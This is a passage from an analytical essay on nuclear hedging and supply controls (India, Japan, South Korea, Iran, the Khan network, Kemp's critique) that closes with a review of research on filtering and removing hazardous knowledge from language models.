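
India's intentions shifted. In early October 1964, less than two weeks before China tested its first bomb, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, said publicly that India could build one within 18 months of deciding to. This is almost exactly what Levite means by hedging. The government soon approved preliminary work on nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which the United States was also exploring. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

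Other countries had plenty of warning before India's nuclear test. India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its reactor and reprocessing plant were free of inspections, and its leading scientist had announced how quickly he could build a weapon. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told Indira Gandhi that using Canadian equipment for an explosive would force Canada to reconsider its help. But a peaceful nuclear explosive uses the same hardware as a bomb, so India could interpret its promise of peaceful use to allow one. The plutonium did not come from India's power stations, which were under inspection.

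India then waited another 24 years before it tested again and declared itself a nuclear-armed state. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, uses this "long march" as the main test of his theory. India's case also shows that hedging is not necessarily permanent, since a state can hedge for decades and still end up with a bomb.

### Japan: a large fuel cycle and no bomb

Japan has the same kinds of plants that India kept away from inspectors, but the IAEA inspects Japan's. Japan enriches uranium, has separated plutonium at a plant in Tokai, and has been building a much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho since 1993. It has little fuel of its own, and its declared purpose is to get more energy from imported uranium. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* notes that Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and has complied with its safeguards since they took effect in 1977.

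Japan's government has considered building a bomb at least twice. It made a secret assessment after China's first nuclear test, when it was also worried about America's commitment to defend Japan. Its Defense Agency made another in 1995, during the crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme. Both concluded that Japan should keep relying on American protection. Besides its fuel plants, Japan has a solid-fuel rocket for launching satellites, which could be a starting point for a long-range missile.

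The best evidence of intent is what Japanese officials have said. Fuhrmann quotes two former defence ministers. One said the country's nuclear capacity had "very great defensive deterrent functions", and the other called it a "tacit nuclear deterrent". An unnamed defence official said that if a North Korean missile hit Japan, even without a nuclear warhead, Japan would probably start the process of building a bomb. Narang argues that whenever Japan's security situation has changed, its leaders have publicly hinted that it might build nuclear weapons, and the United States has responded by reaffirming its promise to protect Japan.

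These statements support the view that Japan uses its capacity as insurance, but they don't show that it built the plants for that reason. Ministers may simply have noticed a benefit that came with an energy policy. Llewelyn Hughes calls this "institutional hedging", meaning that policymakers never adopted hedging as a national strategy but made sure that the formal barriers to a bomb could be overcome. Whitlark and Mehta, who generally find that security drives latency, describe Japan's present aims as purely civilian. Inspectors can confirm that nobody has diverted the plutonium, but they can't determine what a future government would do with it.

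### South Korea: a programme stopped and a debate reopened

In South Korea, outsiders intervened before the reprocessing plant was built. In the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme. His government also negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which it presented as part of its civilian programme. After India's test, the United States scrutinised such purchases much more closely. It put pressure on France and South Korea, and warned Seoul that the alliance and the financing for its next power reactor were at risk. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early the next year.

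Park's intentions are better documented than most. In 1975 he told American journalists that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost the protection of American ones. The plant had a plausible civilian purpose, but the clearest sign of the government's military purpose was that it combined the plant with secret weapons work. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had also separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. The amounts were far too small for a weapon, and the government said it had not authorised the work.

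South Korea has one of the world's largest fleets of power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so it isn't a latent state by the definition that counts such plants, although Narang includes it among the hedgers. Its politicians have still used the prospect of a bomb. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April, the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay within the treaty.

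South Korea and the United States are currently in dispute over nuclear fuel. In negotiations for their 2015 civil nuclear agreement, South Korea asked for advance consent to enrich uranium and to reprocess spent fuel of American origin, but didn't get it (Ellen Kim, 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). At a summit in October 2025, Presidents Trump and Lee Jae Myung agreed to expand South Korea's authority to do both. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began in June 2026 (Park Ji-won, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July they had made much less progress than expected, according to Yoo Shin-mo (2026) of the Korean news agency Newspim.

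That month the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could eventually allow enrichment there, subject to a two-year joint study. A day later President Trump put the deal in doubt by demanding that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel, but the deal had already caused resentment in Seoul. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) calls the American position inconsistent. Maru Kim's *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington's Nuclear Rules* (2026) accepts that the old limits responded to real proliferation risks but argues that both South Korea and the fuel market have changed.

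The published case for South Korean enrichment is about energy security, and there is no public proof that the government wants a plant as a step towards a bomb. A plant would still shorten the route to one. The need for a plant is also debatable. In October 2026 a US official in Seoul said Washington had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park Ji-won's *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, 2026). The official also said the existing agreement doesn't stop Korean firms from joining American projects, which left open the question of enrichment in South Korea.

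Volpe's trade-off takes an unusual form here. Talk of a bomb may have helped South Korea get stronger promises of protection, but it makes Washington less willing to approve a fuel plant. Eliot Kang, formerly the State Department's top non-proliferation official, warned that rhetoric about nuclear arms could complicate the talks (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

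### What hedging would mean in AI

Whitlark and Mehta suggested in 2019 that lessons from nuclear latency might apply to drones and cyber tools, which also have civilian uses. Levite's definition of hedging, if extended to AI, would cover a developer or government that deliberately kept an offensive capability within easy reach through legitimate work, such as securing software, so that it could later use the capability or bargain with it. Having the capability would not by itself count as hedging, because a company can unintentionally develop a model that is good at breaking into networks.

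There is little evidence of AI hedging in this sense. Anthropic's documented decision to reserve some models' full hacking ability for vetted security teams shows that the ability exists and that the company has a stated defensive purpose. A company with no interest in attacking anyone would do the same, so the decision is not evidence of a plan to hold the ability in reserve for attack or leverage. Governments have more obvious reasons to want such a reserve, but a motive isn't evidence of intent either. The studies of hedging by Levite, Narang, Volpe and Fuhrmann cover nuclear programmes and don't document any government or company treating an AI model this way. When an audience member asked Fuhrmann about AI in 2024, he talked about its possible effects on nuclear arsenals.

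The three kinds of evidence in *Iran's Nuclear Programme* would still be a reasonable place to start. An analyst could ask whether a model has been trained for attacks that its declared purpose doesn't require, what the organisation's leaders tell their own staff, and whether they let outsiders test the model. An internal document like the Brazilian one, which described the capability as a source of bargaining power, would be much stronger evidence than a high score on a hacking test.

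The nuclear comparison also fails in an important way, because a nuclear hedger still has to enrich more uranium or extract plutonium before it has a bomb, and other states may notice. A developer whose model can already carry out an attack only has to change who may use it, or for what. That developer is more like a state that has a finished bomb and a policy of not using it. A better parallel to hedging is a general programming model that its owner could quickly fine-tune for attacks. Even then, Volpe's sweet spot may be very small. The owner could easily make a believable threat but would struggle to make a believable promise of restraint, because deleting the model in front of inspectors wouldn't prove that no copy remained.

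## How well controls on sensitive nuclear technology have worked

American pressure left South Korea with many reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plants. Outsiders have tried to do the same almost everywhere, letting any country that wants reactors have them while limiting enrichment and reprocessing to as few countries as possible. By a simple count they have mostly succeeded, since RSIS lists only five countries that enrich uranium besides Iran and the states with nuclear weapons. But the controls were least effective against the governments that most wanted a bomb.

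### A treaty that allows fuel plants

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 agreed not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can build a fuel plant openly and decide about weapons later. Miller quotes two veterans of the American weapons laboratories who call this a "giant loophole". A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice.

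IAEA inspectors mainly check that the material a government has declared is still where it should be. They weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. Under the agency's guidelines, they should verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

Inspections work much better at declared sites than at hidden ones. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted inspections and still ran a large secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where they found evidence soon after arriving in 1992 that the country had processed plutonium it hadn't declared. But this did not stop the programme, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

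After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places a government hasn't declared. Without it, the agency can say that declared material is accounted for, but it can't credibly rule out a secret plant.

### The suppliers' rules

Because the treaty permits fuel plants, the countries that could sell them took on the job of keeping them scarce. In response to India's 1974 nuclear test, seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group publishes one list of items made specifically for nuclear use and another of dual-use goods such as special steels and vacuum pumps. In its first guidelines, published in 1978, the group asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology but did not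 ban such sales.

The suppliers also changed what a buyer had to accept. Under the older rules, inspections could be limited to the imported plant, so a country could run another plant next door without inspections. Pakistan had an agreement of this kind. A 1978 US law made American exports conditional on full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of *all* a country's nuclear activities. The rest of the group did not adopt the same condition until 1992, after Iraq had shown how much a determined buyer could collect from Western firms.

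The group's rules are not legally binding, and its members have made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008 they exempted India from the full-scope safeguards condition at the request of the United States, even though the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test.

### American pressure in the 1970s

In the 1970s the United States, without waiting for common rules, tried to stop five countries from acquiring fuel plants. The results varied widely.

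| Country | What Washington opposed | Immediate result | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | A reprocessing plant from France | Seoul cancelled the order in 1976 | No fuel plant, apart from small laboratory experiments |
| Taiwan | Reprocessing work at home and purchases abroad | Taiwan closed its reprocessing laboratory in 1977 | Secret work resumed, and in 1988 Washington made Taiwan shut the research reactor behind it |
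| Pakistan | A reprocessing plant from France | France withdrew in 1978 | Pakistan built a bomb with enriched uranium |
| Brazil | Enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany | West Germany kept the deal, but in 1977 stopped offering reprocessing plants to new customers | The armed forces secretly developed centrifuges, which Brazil revealed in 1987 |
| Iran | Reprocessing of American fuel without American consent | The Shah's government accepted limits in a draft agreement of 1978 | The 1979 revolution ended the deal before it took effect |

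South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence and for much of their nuclear fuel and finance. The United States could threaten to withdraw all of this support at once, and both governments gave in, although it had to press Taiwan twice. Brazil and Pakistan had less to lose. West Germany had a very large reactor contract at stake and refused to cancel it.

Denying a country sensitive nuclear technology makes the easy, open route to a fuel plant more expensive. A government that only half wants the option of building a bomb will usually give it up, but one that badly wants a bomb will look for another route, which is likely to be slower and more secret.

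Pakistan is the clearest example. In *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) examined why ten states chose uranium or plutonium for their weapons programmes. They report that Pakistan finished the French plant alone only in the early 2000s, more than twenty years after France pulled out. By then it had tested uranium bombs. France's withdrawal delayed the plutonium route by decades and the bomb itself by much less. The withdrawal did not cause the switch to centrifuges, which Pakistan had started working on about two years earlier, but it did leave them as the quickest option.

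Bombing a plant, like refusing to sell one, can push a country to seek weapons by another method. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq first tried to replace it, then moved its weapons effort to uranium enrichment. Because export controls made modern equipment hard to get, Iraq used electromagnetic separation, a 1940s method that needed only simple equipment. The method was slow and expensive, but inspectors missed Iraq's use of it.

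The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985, agreed to mutual inspections with Argentina in 1991 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. It still enriches uranium, but under inspection. Pakistan's rivalry with India continued, and the delay did not change the outcome.

### Buying fuel instead of making it

Refusing to sell sensitive nuclear technology is easier to defend if the buyer loses nothing by it, which for a reactor owner means still having a reliable supply of fuel. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons. Russia keeps a similar reserve.

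Suppliers have cut countries off from nuclear fuel. The United States had promised fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but stopped deliveries because India would not accept the full-scope safeguards that the 1978 US law required. France took over the supply in 1982. Grape and colleagues note that Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, in the mid-1970s but never received any of its output. Iranian officials have used such experiences to argue that their country needs its own plant. The argument has some basis, though it is also convenient for a government that may want a plant for other reasons.

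Some buyers have gone further and renounced fuel plants in a binding agreement. The United Arab Emirates did this in 2009 in exchange for American nuclear cooperation, and now has four large reactors, built by a South Korean company. Taiwan accepted similar terms in 2014. These agreements come closest to the outcome that outsiders want, but few countries have signed one. The Emirates' agreement is the best example so far, but it lets the country ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal. The 2026 American agreement with Saudi Arabia could eventually allow enrichment there, and may therefore weaken the Emirates' agreement.

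The market for enriched uranium is also making it harder to persuade countries not to build their own enrichment plants. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, according to RSIS, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. As a result, some countries are considering building plants to secure their supply. One proposal would confine enrichment and reprocessing to the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. RSIS objects that this would deepen both the dependence on Russia and the inequality between states, which many treaty members already resent.

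### The Khan network

Supplier controls assume that suppliers are governments or companies that obey them. That assumption failed with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco. British, Dutch and German partners had founded Urenco in 1971 to sell enrichment services, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Khan took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build the plant that made its first bomb material.

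Khan then sold the centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network used front companies and workshops in several countries, so that no single shipment looked like an enrichment plant. Grape and colleagues call his help crucial to the rapid success of Iran's centrifuge programme. They also find that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all put less emphasis on the plutonium route once they had his technology. Exporters and satellite surveillance focused most on reactors and reprocessing plants, and centrifuges could produce weapons material without them.

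Grape and colleagues argue that export controls and safeguards made smuggling networks attractive to Pakistan. North Korea had little legal nuclear trade and relied on such a network for vital equipment. This is the worst side effect of denial, because a state that buys from smugglers doesn't have to accept inspections in return and may become a supplier itself.

The network collapsed in 2003 and 2004, after Western governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its programme, and Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that most of the equipment went to the United States. Libya had spent years buying parts without getting a working plant, so money and designs were evidently not enough to build one.

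### Kemp's case against technology controls

A more fundamental objection is that a country may not need a supplier at all. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified British and American government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Access to technology, by Kemp's account, stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

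Centrifuges are also small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from the article in which Kemp says that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and be extremely hard to find. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. MIT News reports Kemp's conclusion that today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. He thinks governments should focus less on technology and more on why states want weapons.

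Kemp is probably right about the centrifuge. The technology has not advanced for half a century, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere, and Brazil's secret programme fits his argument well. But his strongest claim is about what states could do, and what they have actually done is less alarming. In the ten programmes that Grape and colleagues studied, no state got its first bomb from centrifuges it had designed itself. Pakistan used stolen designs, South Africa used a different and very inefficient process, and the others that succeeded started with plutonium or built huge plants of an older type.

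One explanation is that building a centrifuge is easier than running thousands of them together for years. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whom Miller lists among the critics of supply-side theories, argues that many weapons programmes fail because of bad management. Libya fits that account. A second explanation, which Kemp himself gives, is that most countries able to build centrifuges don't want a bomb. Nobody can rule out a third possibility, that some plants have stayed hidden.

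The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Even if technology controls only delay a programme, they are still useful as long as somebody uses the time to change the government's mind. But Kemp's evidence does rule out relying on controls alone.

### How the 2015 deal limited Iran

By 2015, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and knew how to make more, so outsiders could no longer deny it the ability to enrich uranium. The nuclear deal therefore let Iran keep some enrichment, with limits meant to allow civilian work while keeping its breakout time at a year or more.

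Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, keep a stockpile of at most 300 kg, and enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at one site. It also agreed not to reprocess spent fuel, and it filled the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak with concrete. Inspectors could visit the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, which addressed part of Kemp's worry, because a secret enrichment plant would need a source of centrifuges.

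The limits depended on one another. The table gives rough estimates of the time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb, 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment. The estimates are based on an assumed output of 0.9 separative work units per centrifuge per year and exclude the time needed to rearrange the machines.

| Limits in force | Work needed (units) | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
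| All three | 4,400 | 12 months |
| No limit on centrifuges (19,000 running) | 4,400 | 3 months |
| No limit on the stockpile (ample uranium at 3.67%) | 1,460 | 4 months |
| No limit on the stockpile or the enrichment level (ample uranium at 60%) | 110 | 9 days |

Removing either of the first two protections would have cut Iran's breakout time from a year to a few months. The enrichment level mattered most once Iran had a large stock of enriched uranium, because it had already done most of the enrichment work by then.

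Iran gave up little electricity under the deal. The permitted centrifuges could have supplied only about 3% of the enrichment that one large power reactor needs, and Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, ran on Russian fuel. But Iranian leaders also valued enrichment as a matter of national pride and perhaps as a hedge.

Critics of the Iran deal fairly objected that its limits were temporary. The limit on centrifuges was due to start loosening after ten years, around the beginning of 2026, and the other two were to end after fifteen. Even if everyone had honoured the deal, it would only have delayed Iran's nuclear programme. But it worked as intended while it lasted. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and Iran only began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions.

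### From limits to air strikes

Iran then abandoned the limits one by one. It started enriching uranium to 20% on 4 January 2021 and to 60% on 17 April, according to Friess and colleagues. Its stock of highly enriched uranium rose from 123.5 kg in February 2024 to 274.8 kg a year later.

Iran cut back inspections as well. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, says inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021. The same month, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new plants. So by 2025 the agency still knew how much uranium Iran had at declared sites, but had not known for four years how many centrifuges Iran had.

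On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, Reuters reports, but Israel started bombing that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the damage has stopped enrichment.

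Before the bombing, IAEA inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. A year later the agency could not give "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched stockpile. The agency and Western governments believe most of the 60% material is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it.

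Attempts to restore inspections have failed so far. Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The two governments set a 17 August deadline to settle the remaining issues and missed it.

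By late November the talks were deadlocked. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its uranium stockpile and stop enriching, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* (2026). Iran's top security official repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was still ready to negotiate if it saw sincerity from Washington (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

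In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, the only site inspectors visited in Iran was Bushehr, a power reactor that runs on imported fuel. It is the one part of Iran's programme that takes the form outsiders always wanted, and controls there have stayed in place through two wars.

Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. This may be an excuse, but a government that expects air strikes has a reason to hide the location of its uranium. Vaynman and Volpe thought that nuclear inspections revealed too little about a country's armed forces to cause this kind of problem, but that holds only while nobody is using the findings to choose targets.

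Whether the strikes worked better than the deal depends on whether one counts Iran's capacity to enrich uranium or how much outsiders know about it. Iran probably has far less capacity than it had in early 2025. But in theory some 130 of its oldest centrifuges could turn part of its 60% enriched uranium into enough material for one bomb in a year. Kemp warned about small, hidden plants of this kind. Under the deal, outsiders could estimate the breakout time and see whether it was changing, but nobody outside Iran has had the figures to calculate it since the strikes.

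### Conditions that made control work

Four conditions recur in the cases where control worked, and each can be checked separately for another technology.

- **Few suppliers.** In the mid-1970s a handful of governments could sell a reprocessing plant, so persuading France was enough to block two sales. The condition fails when suppliers compete for orders, as West Germany did in Brazil, or when a smuggler has the designs.
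- **A scarce input.** Uranium ore is not scarce enough to help, and Grape and colleagues found that its availability affected the choice of route in only one of their ten cases. The real bottleneck was the plant, and Kemp's evidence suggests that it has widened.
- **Observable plants.** Satellites can spot a reactor's cooling towers and the heat it gives off. An enrichment plant is compact and emits little, which is one reason why control has worked better against plutonium than against enriched uranium.
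- **Dependence on trade.** South Korea and Taiwan would have lost fuel, finance and protection. North Korea had almost no nuclear trade to lose, and South Africa was already under sanctions for apartheid.

None of these was enough by itself. Pakistan faced few suppliers and still built nuclear weapons, and North Korea made its first plutonium in a reactor that satellites could see. Dependence on trade seems to have mattered most, but the countries that relied on American fuel usually relied on American protection too, so it is hard to tell which made them give in. Dependence on trade also works only while the countries offering the trade keep their side of the bargain. Iran accepted limits in exchange for trade in 2015, and it had much less reason to keep them after the United States took the trade away.

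## Removing dangerous knowledge from language models

Inspectors and suppliers cannot control a model once its developer has published the weights. A developer who wants to publish a useful model without a dangerous capability therefore has to deal with that capability before release.

Researchers have tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data, steering what the model learns from it into a part they can delete, and removing the knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In small models, filtering and deletion both remove much of a subject with little damage to everything else, while unlearning does more damage and its effects don't last as long. But none of these methods makes the knowledge hard to restore for someone who already has suitable data.

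### Measuring removal and recovery

Nearly all of these experiments have the same design. Researchers pick a subject for the model to forget and a neighbouring one for it to keep. They train one model normally, as a baseline, and intervene in a second to remove the first subject. They measure the damage from removal by how much worse the second model does than the baseline on the subject it should have kept. They then train the second model further on the forgotten subject until it matches the baseline. The amount of training this takes is a large part of the effort needed to recover the knowledge.

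Most of the studies measure knowledge by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

A model that gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow has a low loss.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret because a small improvement can take a lot of extra training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore convert them into compute. If a filtered model trained with compute C has loss ℓ on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with compute C₀(ℓ), the slowdown is C / C₀(ℓ). A slowdown of 10 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth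 of the compute. Ideally, the slowdown is very large for the forgotten subject and close to 1 for everything else.

The experiments mostly remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as medicine, general biology or Spanish. Academic-sized models are too weak to do anything dangerous even without a filter, so removing dangerous knowledge from them would have no measurable effect. Using stand-ins is sensible, but the results carry over only if dangerous knowledge is about as separable from related knowledge as medicine is from biology.

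### Filtering the training data

Rathi and Radford tried to produce models with knowledge of biology but not of medicine. They used a classifier (a separate, smaller model that labels text) to mark the medical parts of educational web pages, then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on those pages. The classifier had to take into account the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can be a term from virology or from computer security.

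They compared two ways of using these labels. Document filtering drops every page that the classifier labels as medical. Token filtering keeps the page but either replaces its medical tokens with a placeholder or stops the model from learning to predict them. Token filtering did better because it could remove the same amount of medical knowledge while losing less knowledge of biology.

In the 1.8-billion-parameter model, replacing medical tokens gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size if the amount of data grows in proportion. So the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 20 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. The 7,000 figure is a little uncertain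 because it seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below 61 million parameters, the size of the smallest model in the study.

Loss also overstates the effect of token filtering, because the method interferes directly with how the model learns to predict the filtered tokens. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and also gave their largest models exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the American licensing exam. On health questions that they answered in their own words, the token-filtered models were at least ten times less correct than the baseline, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects.

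Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but they depended heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when the researchers added even a few more errors. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious and training a larger model on the rest, but the more aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

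After refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the baseline did, and still answered ordinary ones. This was unexpected, because a model that knows nothing about a subject might be unable to recognise questions it should refuse. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a token-filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. The token-filtered model struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily use this effect to allow questions about one and block the other.

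In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge closer to a real danger and used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. The team, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Experts wrote these questions as a harmless proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

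Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. That was 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% in a final stage that used higher-quality text. A less strict version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and kept almost half of them. The whole process used less than 1% of the training compute.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP questions correctly. The filtered models scored at chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options, but above chance when the options were visible. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology. Filtering therefore had little downside for a developer who doesn't mind discarding a good deal of harmless biology.

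Anthropic found a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, making this one of the few studies aimed at the actual hazard. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing would give 25%, and the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above that level. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge showed no significant drop. But the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the test had little room to show either success or failure. The study did not test whether the removed knowledge could be recovered.

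Its most useful finding may be that the classifier best at spotting artificial examples of dangerous text, built on one of Anthropic's large models, failed on real training data. When the researchers added it as a second check on that data, the filtered model did slightly better on dangerous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that "harmful" is hard to define in a short instruction.

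Developers already filter the training data of some models they release. In a document quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the data for an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the developers of some biology models leave out viral sequences. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI complained to Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about what they filter. Most of the detailed public evidence on filtering therefore comes from models much smaller than the ones people use.

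### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a company that also wanted a version for vaccine researchers would have to train it separately, at great expense. Filtering also goes wrong when documents are mislabeled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

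Their alternative is to let the model learn everything but control where it stores the knowledge. They tested this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units), and text labelled as biology could change only this part. When the text clearly wasn't biology, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. On all other text, they trained the whole network normally. After training, they set the reserved part to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology.

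The method works well even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model that had seen about 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same unlabelled text, the model would have learned from all of it.

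The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7% of its training text. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, and more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. It reduced general performance by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would.

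Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once by adding separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. In their main experiment, a batch of virology text always trained the virology module, but trained the general part of the network only about half the time. After training, a developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, so a single run produces 16 versions of the model.

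At 800 million parameters, these versions performed about as well as separately filtered models on both retained and removed subjects. Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap on removed subjects widened as the models grew, while performance on retained subjects stayed close to the baseline.

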